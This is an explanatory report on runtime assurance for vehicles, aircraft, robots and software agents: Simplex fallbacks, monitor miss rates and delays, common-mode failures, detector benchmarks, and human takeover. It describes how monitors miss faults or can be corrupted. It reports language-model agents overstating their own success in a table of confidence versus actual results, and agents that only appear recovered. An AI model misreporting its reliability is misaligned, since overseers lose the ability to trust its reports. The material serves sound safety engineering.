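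Infrequent checks use up the margin too. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle with several risk levels. At the safest level, the monitor can misclassify the risk for two cycles before the vehicle breaks its safe-distance rule. At the next level it can do so for only one cycle, and at the most dangerous level it has to be right every time. If the monitor checks only a quarter as often, it may miss the first rise in risk and engage the fallback too late. The checking interval has to suit every speed and acceleration in the operational design domain, so an interval that works in town may be too long for a motorway.

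In an experiment in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm stopped the run, and more runs became unsafe when the alarm was set to come later. The share of unsafe runs was 10.56% with an early setting and 22.22% and 36.11% with two later settings, although the stop itself was the same.

Few machines have a recoverable set as simple as *v*²/12. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the hardest part of a Simplex design, because it must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. While the vehicle drives, the paper's method calculates every position it could reach in the near future. The safety controller takes over if any of these positions overlaps with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach.

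### Slowing down before the emergency

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s in fog and can see only 60 metres ahead. When a stationary lorry comes into view, the 1.2-second delay leaves 24 metres for braking, and the car hits the lorry at about 25 m/s. Even with no delay, it would hit the lorry at about 13 m/s, so the car was already unrecoverable before the lorry appeared on its camera.

The car must already be travelling slowly enough to stop within 60 metres. Its stopping distance is 1.2*v* + *v*²/12, so its speed must stay below about 20.5 m/s (74 km/h). The table gives the speed limits for other distances, rounded down to the nearest half metre per second. The last column assumes a wet road on which the car can brake at only 3 m/s².

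| Distance the car can see | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 111 m | 30 m/s | 22 m/s |
| 80 m | 24.5 m/s | 18.5 m/s |
| 60 m | 20.5 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 40 m | 15.5 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 20 m | 9.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s |

These speeds protect only against stationary obstacles. An oncoming car closes the gap faster, and a pedestrian can step out well inside the visible distance.

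A faster monitor that halves the delay to 0.6 seconds raises the limit for 60 metres of visibility only from about 20.5 to about 23.5 m/s, still far below 30 m/s. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² from 30 to 20.5 m/s takes almost five seconds and 120 metres, so the car should start slowing as visibility declines, before it falls to 60 metres.

The monitor therefore has to measure how far ahead the car can detect obstacles, because waiting until one appears is too late. Restricting speed keeps the car recoverable even if an undetected obstacle lies ahead, which an emergency fallback cannot do.

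### Runtime assurance in aircraft and robots

"Runtime assurance" is the broader name for designs in which a monitor and a backup keep an unverified controller safe during operation. Aviation particularly needs such designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for critical flight controls is no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*r* rule, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, and the testing would have to start again after each significant update.

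*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes how engineers can concentrate verification on the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, so that an aircraft can use an advanced controller that does not meet current certification standards by itself. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, defines such an architecture. If the authorities give no credit for the reliability of an AI agent used as the advanced controller, the other three parts must together meet the whole safety target, but they are at least simple enough for engineers to analyse.

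The survey's example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The manoeuvre would be useless for flying a mission, but it only has to get the aircraft away from the ground.

Learned systems for aircraft can follow the same pattern. He and Schumann, of NASA's Ames Research Center and its contractor KBR, studied a neural network that uses a camera to guide an uncrewed aircraft down the centre of a runway. They combined statistical analysis of the network with a runtime monitoring architecture to help meet the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's objectives for machine learning. Both are useful because analysis before flight can show where the network tends to go wrong, but not whether the camera lens is wet on a particular flight.

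Engineers can also check a fallback's safety during operation instead of proving it in advance, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) did in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In this kind of design, the computer always holds a complete escape plan that has passed a safety check. It allows the agent's next command only if it can find a valid plan to follow afterwards, and otherwise carries out the plan it already holds. The fallback can therefore be a neural network or another powerful method that engineers could not verify beforehand. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. The safety proof still depends on the model used to predict where each plan leads.

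Monitors for robots can be very small. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes one for a lunar rover. Its example rules keep the speed below 0.5 m/s, the motor current below five amperes and the predicted time to a collision above two seconds. If the agent's next action would break a rule, the rover usually halts. The switching logic has only five states and twelve transitions, so Kaczmarek could check all of them, and it typically runs in 0.35 milliseconds. A person on Earth could not replace the monitor, because a signal takes at least two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back.

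Such monitors can switch back too readily. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller regains control once the system is "safe and stable". This condition describes the robot's motion, not the agent's reliability. A halted cart is stable even if its lens is still wet. To prevent rapid switching, Kaczmarek's rover holds its safe state for at least two seconds, or until it meets certain stability conditions. If a lens takes ten minutes to clear, a two-second hold could allow up to 300 switches to the fallback.

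The operator should count each intervention as evidence about the agent in a CUSUM score, as with hard braking. When the score exceeds its threshold, the operator should suspend the agent until it passes the reinstatement trials, even if every intervention ended safely.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer around vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. It also proposes that the perception software report its confidence, the conditions in which its output should be reliable, and when its status is unknown or degraded. A monitor that receives only the label "pedestrian" can't tell whether the label is based on a clear view or a guess. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the design.

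### Slowing, stopping or continuing on backup equipment

A restriction works when the operator knows how it offsets the fault, as when an agent slows down because visibility is poor. But an agent that has started to mistake people for posts may still do so at half speed, and slowing it down only makes the result less severe.

A safe stop demands much less of the equipment than driving on, because it is over quickly. Suppose a backup controller fails once in 10,000 hours. Braking from 30 m/s at 6 m/s² takes five seconds, and the backup has about a one in seven million chance of failing in that time. Driving ten kilometres to the next exit at 20 m/s takes 500 seconds, which raises the chance to about one in 72,000. The longer drive may still be the better choice, because a car that stops in a foggy traffic lane can be hit from behind. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic have also caused problems.

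Backup equipment lets the machine finish its job, but it adds cost and protects mainly against faults that affect one unit at a time. A second steering motor helps when the first burns out, but a second computer running the same software on the same camera image will make the same mistake as the first. Restarting the computer may clear a software fault without any spare equipment, though something has to keep the machine safe during the restart.

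*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) considers restarts, Simplex and duplicate controllers for a car following another. In the Simplex version, random failures of the main controller let the gap shrink until it reached the switching limit. The safety controller then slowed the car and the gap grew again. The trial assumed that the safety controller had no faults.

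The responses work best in sequence. A car with a failing camera might first slow down, then continue on its backup to the next lay-by, and stop in its lane only if the backup also fails. Each stage must keep the next one possible. For example, while the backup drives to the lay-by, the car must stay slow enough to make an emergency stop within the distance it can see.

### What happens when the monitor is wrong

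The Simplex guarantee assumes that the monitor judges the state correctly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) points out that published versions assume either that the monitor knows the true state or that its errors are random and within known bounds. Real monitors miss emergencies, raise false alarms and take time to respond.

The most dangerous error is classing an unsafe state as safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a test for this error. The engineers estimated the region of states from which their fallback controller could recover, then simulated starting points along its boundary, varying the parameters of their machine model by 5%. The fallback recovered from every point they simulated, which suggests that their estimate was cautious. They acknowledge that sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee, and it becomes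 impractical when the state has many dimensions.

Another reply is to accept that the monitor errs and calculate the remaining risk. According to Al-Eryani, the strongest result of this type is Kaczmarek's upper bound on the probability of failure over a finite period, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026. Kaczmarek calculates the bound from the monitor's measured rate of missed emergencies, its false alarm rate and the distribution of its detection delays.

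A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how these quantities combine. Suppose a robot has 50 emergencies a year. The monitor misses 0.1% of them and detects another 0.2% too late for the fallback to help, and the fallback fails in 0.05% even when it takes over in time. The probability of at least one such failure in a year is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 50 × 0.35%, or 17.5%. If the monitor also causes 200 unnecessary stops a year and each has a 0.01% chance of leading to an accident, this upper bound rises by two percentage points to 19.5%. Halving the late detections would lower the bound by five points, while halving the misses would lower it by only two and a half, so this operator should buy a faster monitor before a more sensitive one.

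The miss rate has to come from somewhere, and recorded faults are usually scarce. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives a limit on the probability that a calibrated monitor misses a fault by the time the fallback has to act:

P(miss) ≤ *δ* + 1/(*N* + 1) + *D*.

Here *δ* is the designer's target miss rate, *N* is the number of recorded examples used for calibration, and *D* is a penalty for any difference between the calibration data and actual use in the situations where the robot has to stop. With a target of 5% and 99 examples, the limit is 6% plus *D*. More data shrinks the second term but not the third, so a monitor calibrated in dry weather may have a much higher miss rate in fog.

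The proof that a fallback is safe may also fail to hold. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) separates this residual risk from the limit on the monitor's risk of error at each step. Small risks per step add up quickly. A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a one-in-a-million risk of error per check allows a total risk of up to 3.6% an hour.

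Al-Eryani notes that a monitor tuned for fewer false alarms lets the machine go further before it switches, which uses up the same margin as a detection delay. In the braking example, a machine moving at 30 m/s travels three metres further for every extra 0.1 seconds the monitor spends confirming an alarm. All of these calculations assume that errors are accidental, and someone who deliberately corrupts the monitor's inputs can make its measured error rates meaningless.

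### When the agent and the fallback fail together

An agent and its fallback can fail together far more often than the product of their failure rates if the same conditions cause both to fail. Suppose both rely on a camera and fail only in fog, which is present on 2% of occasions. In fog, each fails half the time, independently of the other. Each therefore has an overall failure rate of 1%, and multiplying those rates would give a joint failure rate of one in 10,000. In fact, they fail together on 0.5% of occasions, or one in 200, which is 50 times as often.

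Separate hardware does not fully prevent two controllers from failing together, because situations that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, describe it as well known that engineers cannot assume two software channels fail independently.

Making the fallback controller simple can help limit the risk that it fails along with the agent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel paired with one so simple that it may contain no faults. They cautiously assume that a faulty simple channel would fail whenever the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple channel has a fault. If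 the agent fails once in 1,000 occasions and engineers are 99% sure that the fallback has no faults, the limit is one in 100,000.

That multiplication also assumes that the engineers' doubts about the two channels are independent. They may not be, for example because the same team wrote both specifications. Littlewood and Rushby therefore derive a more general limit that needs three estimates instead of two. Even a fallback with no design faults can receive bad data. If it steers by the agent's camera, the fog that disables the agent will disable the fallback too.

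The monitor can also share the fault. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that safety depends on the fallback and the monitor running correctly. If all three run on one computer, overheating may delay the monitor as well as the agent.

A physical fault can invalidate the fallback even when its software is intact. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) notes that such faults change how the machine responds to commands, so a fallback designed for the healthy machine may not work on the damaged one. For example, a monitor might switch to the fallback 111 metres from an obstacle because the engineers assumed braking at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car would still be travelling at about 21 m/s when it reached the obstacle. *RSimplex* proposes a more robust controller to handle physical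 and software failures at the same time. A simpler precaution is to verify the fallback for the worst brakes and road surface in the operational design domain, and accept lower speeds in good conditions.

The most useful fallback is often the one that needs the least information. A car can brake in a straight line with only its brakes and perhaps wheel-speed sensors, but to steer to the hard shoulder it must locate the shoulder and detect whether anyone is on it. A designer can therefore keep the straight-line stop as a last resort that works without the cameras, even if the car can make a better manoeuvre when they are clear.

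### Weak fallbacks and machines that cannot stop

A weak fallback limits the agent even when the agent is working reliably. If the fallback can brake at only 3 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 186 metres of clear road ahead instead of 111, and with 111 metres of visibility it must slow to about 22 m/s. An overcautious estimate of the recoverable set also limits a reliable agent, because the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary.

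One response is to have several fallbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do this for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. During operation, their system works out which states each fallback can recover from in the current context, and it can switch fallbacks during a recovery. This gives the learned controller more room to operate. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and the design also protected it from an unverified controller that had learned by imitation. However, this approach requires more verification, because the switches between fallbacks have to be safe too.

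A person is often a more capable fallback than any simple controller, but usually needs seconds to take over. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 150 metres during a five-second handover, before braking begins. A vehicle that relies on a person therefore needs an automatic fallback until that person is ready.

Some machines have no safe stopped state. The recoverable set is still defined for them, because the fallback only has to keep the machine safe, not stop it. Auto GCAS, for example, pulls an aircraft away from the ground and leaves it flying. For a battery-powered drone, the set shrinks as the battery drains. If the nearest landing site is four minutes away, the drone stops being recoverable when it has less than four minutes of charge left, however well it is flying.

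Infrastructure raises the same problem. Al-Eryani studies learned software that manages mobile networks and makes decisions every ten milliseconds to one second. Switching the network off would cut off its users, so a verified fallback has to keep it running, probably with poorer service. Without such a fallback, Simplex has nothing to switch to, and the operator has to limit the agent to giving advice that a person can check in time, or use it only where losing control would be tolerable.

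## Experiments with monitors that watch learned systems

The calculations for fallback controllers used assumed values for the monitor's miss rate and detection delay. Researchers have begun to measure these two quantities for robots and software agents that learned their behaviour from data. Such systems are harder to monitor than conventional machines because engineers often can't specify in advance what a fault will look like. A robot's "policy" is the trained network that turns its sensor readings into movements.

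### What a monitor can measure

One signal a monitor can use is how unfamiliar the current input is. A neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from lists recorded during good runs. Random network distillation measures unfamiliarity indirectly. Engineers fix one network with random weights and train a second network to copy its outputs on the training data. The second network is less accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so the monitor uses the gap between the two outputs as its score.

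Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause failure. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested simulated robots on boxes of different sizes from those in training. The robots still closed the box in 41% of runs, but three detectors of unfamiliar observations raised an alarm in all of these successful runs. A cart with such a monitor might stop whenever the warehouse installed new shelving.

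Disagreement is a second signal. Several networks trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on strange ones, so the spread of their answers can trigger an alarm. A monitor can also compare repeated outputs of a single network. Agia's detector, STAC, does this for robots that plan several movements at a time. Suppose a robot plans sixteen movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period. STAC samples many versions of each plan, measures the statistical distance *D* between the two sets, and adds up the distances over the run:

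*η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ.

The alarm goes off when *η* exceeds a threshold. STAC needs many samples because a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, so two plans may differ even when nothing is wrong. In one simulated task, a version that used only the smallest distance between individual plans did worse than the simpler detectors that Agia tested.

Internal activations, the numbers that a network's intermediate layers produce, can also give a warning. Engineers record them during successful and failed runs and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. This takes very little extra computing time because the network produces the activations anyway. They need examples of failure and access to the model's internals, and may have to retrain the classifier after each update.

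A robot that has stalled in front of a box may still have familiar inputs and consistent plans, so a monitor has to check whether the task is progressing to catch the failure. Agia gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model that answers written questions about images, a description of the task, the time limit and the video so far, and asked it whether the robot was failing. When GPT-4o received only one image, it answered "failure" for every run, including the successful ones. With the video, it correctly passed 91% of the successful runs.

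Sensor health checks look at the readings themselves. The simplest checks confirm that a reading is recent and physically possible. A stronger check predicts each reading from the others and calculates

*e* = (measured − predicted)² / *S*,

where *S* is the normal variance of the difference. Suppose a cart's wheel sensors imply that a wall is 4.0 metres away, its laser measures 4.3 metres, and the two normally differ by about 0.1 metres. Then *S* is 0.01 and *e* is 9, compared with an average of about 1 in normal service. Something is wrong, but it takes a third measurement to tell whether the fault is in the laser or the wheels. None of the robot experiments below tested such a check by itself.

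### How much warning a monitor gives

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for the Unitree G1, a two-legged robot. The monitor is a learned version of the recoverable set. From the robot's current posture and motion, it estimates how close to standing still a particular balancing controller could bring the robot within three seconds. If the predicted outcome is poor or the estimate is very uncertain, the balancing controller takes over from the walking policy.

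Ordinary walking provides few examples of near-falls, and a monitor trained on it tends to overestimate the robot's chance of recovering from unusual postures. The team therefore trained another controller to steer the simulated robot into unfamiliar postures from which it might still recover. They ran the balancing controller from those postures and added the results to the training data. After 30 rounds, the monitor recognised 89% of the recoverable states in a set of hard pushes, up from 67% at the start.

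The team then ran 4,096 trials for each maximum push length, pushing the simulated robot as it walked. They repeated the trials with a deliberately degraded walking policy, which had to work with very noisy readings and sensor blackouts.

| Walking policy and pushes | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Trials in which the monitor intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no pushes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
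| Healthy, pushes of up to 0.3 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded, no pushes | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded, pushes of up to 0.3 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

In the hardest trials with the healthy walker, an average of 0.58 seconds passed between a high-confidence prediction of a fall and the robot's torso hitting the ground. That may be enough time for software to make the fall less harmful, but it is too short for a person to take control. The monitor activates the balancing controller at a much lower level of risk, so the controller has more time to prevent the fall.

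The monitor prevented far more falls when the walker was degraded. But it also intervened in 93% of the trials without pushes, when only 35% would have ended in a fall. Well over half of these interventions came in trials where the robot would have stayed up anyway. The healthy walker needed no interventions under the same conditions, so a CUSUM score that counted interventions would reveal the degradation within a few walks.

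These figures come from simulations in which Feng and colleagues chose the fault. On a real robot with failing sensors, the monitor and the balancing controller might receive the same bad readings as the walking policy. The team also demonstrated the monitor on a physical G1, but reported no failure rates.

Checks on task progress are much slower. In Agia's experiments, the vision-language model GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer. That delay is tolerable if the robot has stalled but dangerous if it is about to hit someone, so Agia ran the model alongside STAC, which updates its score each time the robot makes a new plan.

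### How often the alarm is right

The two detectors catch different failures. In simulated tasks where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off course, STAC alone caught 44% of failures. Stopping the robot when either detector raised an alarm increased this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, the combination caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, even a detector that misses a quarter of failures would have more than a 5% chance of catching all ten.

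Agia set STAC's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for the chair. This should keep false alarms to about 5% of normal runs, but only if future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Ten runs are also too few to guarantee a 5% rate, since even a threshold at the highest of the ten scores guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm is at most one in eleven.

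Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared several detectors on the same recordings of a real robot. Their own detector, ReAP, has two parts and raises an alarm if either part does. One part scores the current camera image for signs of failure. The other uses the robot's planned movements to predict how a numerical summary of the image will change, and scores the result before the robot moves.

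The team trained ReAP on successful and failed runs labeled only by outcome. They assigned each failed run a risk that rose steadily from 0 at the first image to 1 at the last, so nobody had to mark when the run went wrong. To check whether the predictions depended on the planned movements, they replaced those movements with ones from another run of the same task. In one simulated setting, this reduced the predictor's balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67.

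Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a detector catches and the share of successes that it does not flag. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. The table gives the results for the real robot and the time each detector needs for one check. For detectors that depend on the policy's output, this time includes the 67 milliseconds that the policy itself takes.

| Detector | Main signal | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes | Time per check |
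|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Disagreement between successive plans | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 224 ms |
| RND | Distance from familiar data | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 83 ms |
| LogpZO | Distance from familiar data | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 77 ms |
| FIPER | Distance from familiar data and uncertainty about actions | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 225 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | Internal activations | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 67 ms |
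| ReAP | Current image and predicted effect of the next movements | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 81 ms |

ReAP came first or tied for first on all three tasks, but the other detectors' results varied widely. FIPER matched ReAP on cubes but was almost useless on cloth. STAC scored between 0.55 and 0.72 on these tasks, whereas Agia's results for the chair give a score of 0.85. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector's published accuracy will hold for a different robot and task.

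Early alarms also tend to be less accurate. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulated settings, a detector called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm on average 16% of the way through failed runs, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.53. In another setting, a detector called FIPER reached 0.81, but its average detection time was 81% of the way through the run (counting missed failures as 100%), which may be too late to prevent an accident such as a dropped plate.

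The robot in these trials failed 25 to 50% of the time, which is too often for use in service. If half of all runs fail, a detector that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of successful runs will be correct in 80% of its alarms. If only 1% fail, the same detector will produce 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones in 1,000 runs, so 96% of its alarms will be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only slows the robot for a second, but not if each one calls a technician.

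Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so their results measure detection but not how many plates a timely stop would have saved.

### Why detection may not bring recovery

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) tested detection and recovery together. In each of 120 runs, a software agent had 30 steps to search for passages that would help answer a question. From step 5 onwards, the experiment diverted the agent's searches so that the tool returned real passages about a different question. The monitor worked like the sensor check described above. It measured how far each retrieved passage differed from what the agent expected, scaled the result by the normal variance, and averaged it over the last three steps.

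The monitor detected the problem in 79% of runs, after an average of 7.81 steps. Only 3% of the detected cases recovered, which is about three runs. (Or gives no false alarm rate for undisturbed runs, so it is hard to tell how good a detection rate of 79% is.)

Recovery was rare because the fault persisted. After an alarm, the agent could go back towards an earlier state, give new evidence less weight, or change how it used the search tool. The first two actions changed only the agent, so the tool kept returning passages about the wrong question. When Or removed the third option, no run recovered. The humanoid's balancing controller had an easier task, because it replaced the degraded policy instead of trying to correct it while the fault continued.

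The recovery rate rose to 11% when Or stopped the agent from going back to an earlier state, and to 19% when Or removed the limit on the weight of new evidence. These increases may not be improvements, because a run counted as recovered once the mismatch between expected and retrieved passages fell to 85% of the alarm threshold, and an agent can achieve that by coming to expect the wrong passages. An agent with no recovery controls did much the same. Its mismatch shrank as it moved further from the original question, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 7% of its runs.

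A signal that has returned to normal is weak evidence for reinstating an agent, because the agent may have adapted to the fault rather than recovered. An operator can tell which happened by giving the agent questions with known answers. If the fault is in a tool, the agent should stop or switch to another tool until someone repairs the first one.

### Whether an agent can judge its own condition

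An agent may not be able to report reliably that it is likely to fail, because whatever degrades its work may also degrade its self-assessment, much as tired workers can misjudge their own fatigue. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of how well models estimate their own uncertainty when the data differ from the training data. It is part of a body of work showing that such estimates often get worse under realistic changes. For example, when a classifier reports 90% confidence, it might be right 90% of the time with a clean camera lens but only 60% of the time with a fogged one.

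Language-model agents can state how confident they are, but the probabilities they give are usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. They then asked a second agent, built on the same model, for the probability that the finished work was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success rate |
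|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good work from bad, which is a more serious problem than estimates that are uniformly too high, because an operator could correct those. Given a random pair of one successful and one failed task, the estimates made after the work ranked them correctly 51 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better, at 53 to 64%, although the agents had less information. The difference is within the range of chance for each of the three models, but it is in the same direction for all of them. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewing agent from the difficulty of the task.

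Asking an agent how confident it is during the work would be most useful for detecting degradation, since the operator could still intervene. For GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell in most tasks as the work went on. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally in successful and failed tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's fell more in successful tasks, by an average of 46 percentage points, compared with 38 in failed ones. An operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped many tasks that went on to succeed.

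A different instruction, to look for bugs before giving an estimate, helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks to which the reviewing agent gave a confidence of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad work, and a simple statistical correction gave better-calibrated figures. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad work than for good work, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

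*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate. It concludes that the scores can still help sort tasks by risk, even though operators can't read them as probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues' less favourable results on ranking suggest that operators should check whether the scores sort tasks correctly for each model and type of task.

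Training can improve self-assessment. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state, at every step, its confidence *c* that it would finish the task. The reward for each statement was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the agent eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. This rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of success is 30%, the average reward is highest when *c* is 0.3, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. In simulated household tasks described in text, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

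Most of the improvement came from recognising, often from the first step, which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained much harder. This limits the method's value for temporary degradation, where an agent does badly at a task it normally does well. For example, an agent may correctly report low confidence for every oddly shaped parcel, but still report its usual high confidence for a normal parcel when its lens is fogged.

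Hathidara built a simpler predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output. In tests on recorded runs, it matched or beat the agent's trained confidence in two of three text-based environments. The agent's confidence still contained some additional information, but an operator should compare any self-assessment with a step counter before adopting it.

The same training also disrupted another signal, the model's uncertainty about its next words, which had predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. Training made the model far more certain about its words in general, and in two of the environments it became most certain on steps that led to failure. A monitor that relied on this signal would have become misleading after the training.

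### Decline over long tasks

Agents fail more often on long tasks, but they may not be degrading during them. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that the success rate of language-model agents fell geometrically with the number of steps, with a constant chance of success at each step. Mittal projects a 24% success rate on a hundred-step task, or about 98.6% per step. If the chance of success per step is exactly constant, a monitor would find no decline and a pause would not help. The operator would do better to shorten the task or check the work at intermediate points.

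*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also reports real degradation, in models that were given the knowledge and plan they needed and only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

This suggests restarting the agent with a clean record after an error, but a restart also removes information the agent may need. Mittal found that success declined faster when the agent could see only a limited amount of earlier text. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested an added memory on ten models in *Beyond pass@1*, and it did not improve long-task results for any of them. The operator probably has to remove the errors while keeping the correct intermediate results, which requires a way to tell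 them apart.

Khanal and colleagues ran agents on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours, for a total of 23,392 runs. In software engineering, the average share of the work that agents completed correctly fell from 90% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 74% to 71%. The long tasks were different tasks from the short ones, so the decline in software engineering may reflect harder work as well as agents becoming less reliable during long runs.

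They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector examines the last five times that the agent used a tool and calculates the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is each tool's share of the five uses. Five uses of one tool give an entropy of 0, while one use each of five tools gives 1.61. The alarm goes off if the entropy is high and has risen sharply. The most capable models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. The detector has an obvious blind spot. The researchers count endless repetition as a form of meltdown, but an agent that repeats the same search forever has an entropy of zero, so a monitor also needs a check for repetition.

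Much less is known about decline over days or weeks. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before detectable drift, but its figures come from 847 simulated workflows. They depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence that agents in real use decline at that rate.

To measure slow decline directly, someone would have to give an unchanged agent the same tasks for weeks. Otherwise a change in its results could come from a software update or a harder mix of work. A warehouse could do this by sending each cart round the same test course every morning. Counting failed laps would be too slow, because the CUSUM monitor designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5% needs about 160 tasks, or more than five months at one lap a day. Measuring how far the cart strays from its path each lap could reveal a decline much sooner.

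## Experiments on handing control to people

When a monitor detects that an agent has degraded, the operator can hand the task to a person, who may cope better with an unusual situation than any automatic fallback. That person has to notice the request, understand what is happening, choose an action and carry it out well. Suppose a warehouse worker has to take over the cart with the fogged lens by remote control. The worker may pick up the controller within two seconds but need another twenty to notice a colleague kneeling behind the pallet. Experiments usually measure the time taken to pick up the controller, which is much easier to record.

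### What supervisors lose

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, gives the standard explanation of why handovers are difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. One of the remaining tasks is taking over when the automation fails, and watching a machine all day prepares people poorly for it.

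Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only watched the process for months may perform like the novice. People also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary work.

Operators need time to build awareness of what a process is doing. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

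People also can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, even when they are highly motivated. An automatic alarm has to monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If one of a cart's wheels begins to drag, for example, the software may steer harder the other way, and the supervisor sees the cart travelling straight until the steering reaches its limit.

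*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies and gives no figures for how fast skills fade. Its advice depends on the time available. A person can take over a process that is safe to leave alone for several minutes. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. A car on a motorway is between these two cases and fits neither well.

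### How quickly drivers respond

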